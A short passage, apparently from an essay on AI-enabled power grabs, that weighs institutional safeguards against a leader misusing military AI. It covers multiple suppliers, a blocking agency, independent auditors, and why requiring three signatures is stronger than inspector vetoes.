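| Several military suppliers | Limits the damage to one developer's share | Fails if every supplier obeys him |
| Agency that can block models | Works if it learns of the problem | Fails if he controls its leaders |

If the executives and the head of government conspire, most of the protections in both columns disappear. Comparable AI controlled by others would still help, as would auditors who answer to neither, foreign partners with real control over the data centres, and employees willing to speak out.

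Requiring three independent people to sign off on a dangerous use of AI is safer than allowing it unless one of three inspectors objects, provided that the person who wants it can't appoint the signatories' replacements. That person could get past the inspectors by dismissing all three, whereas dismissing a signatory would leave the order unsigned. Requiring signatures is also slower, so armed forces will want exceptions for emergencies, and a leader planning a coup would have a strong incentive to declare an emergency.
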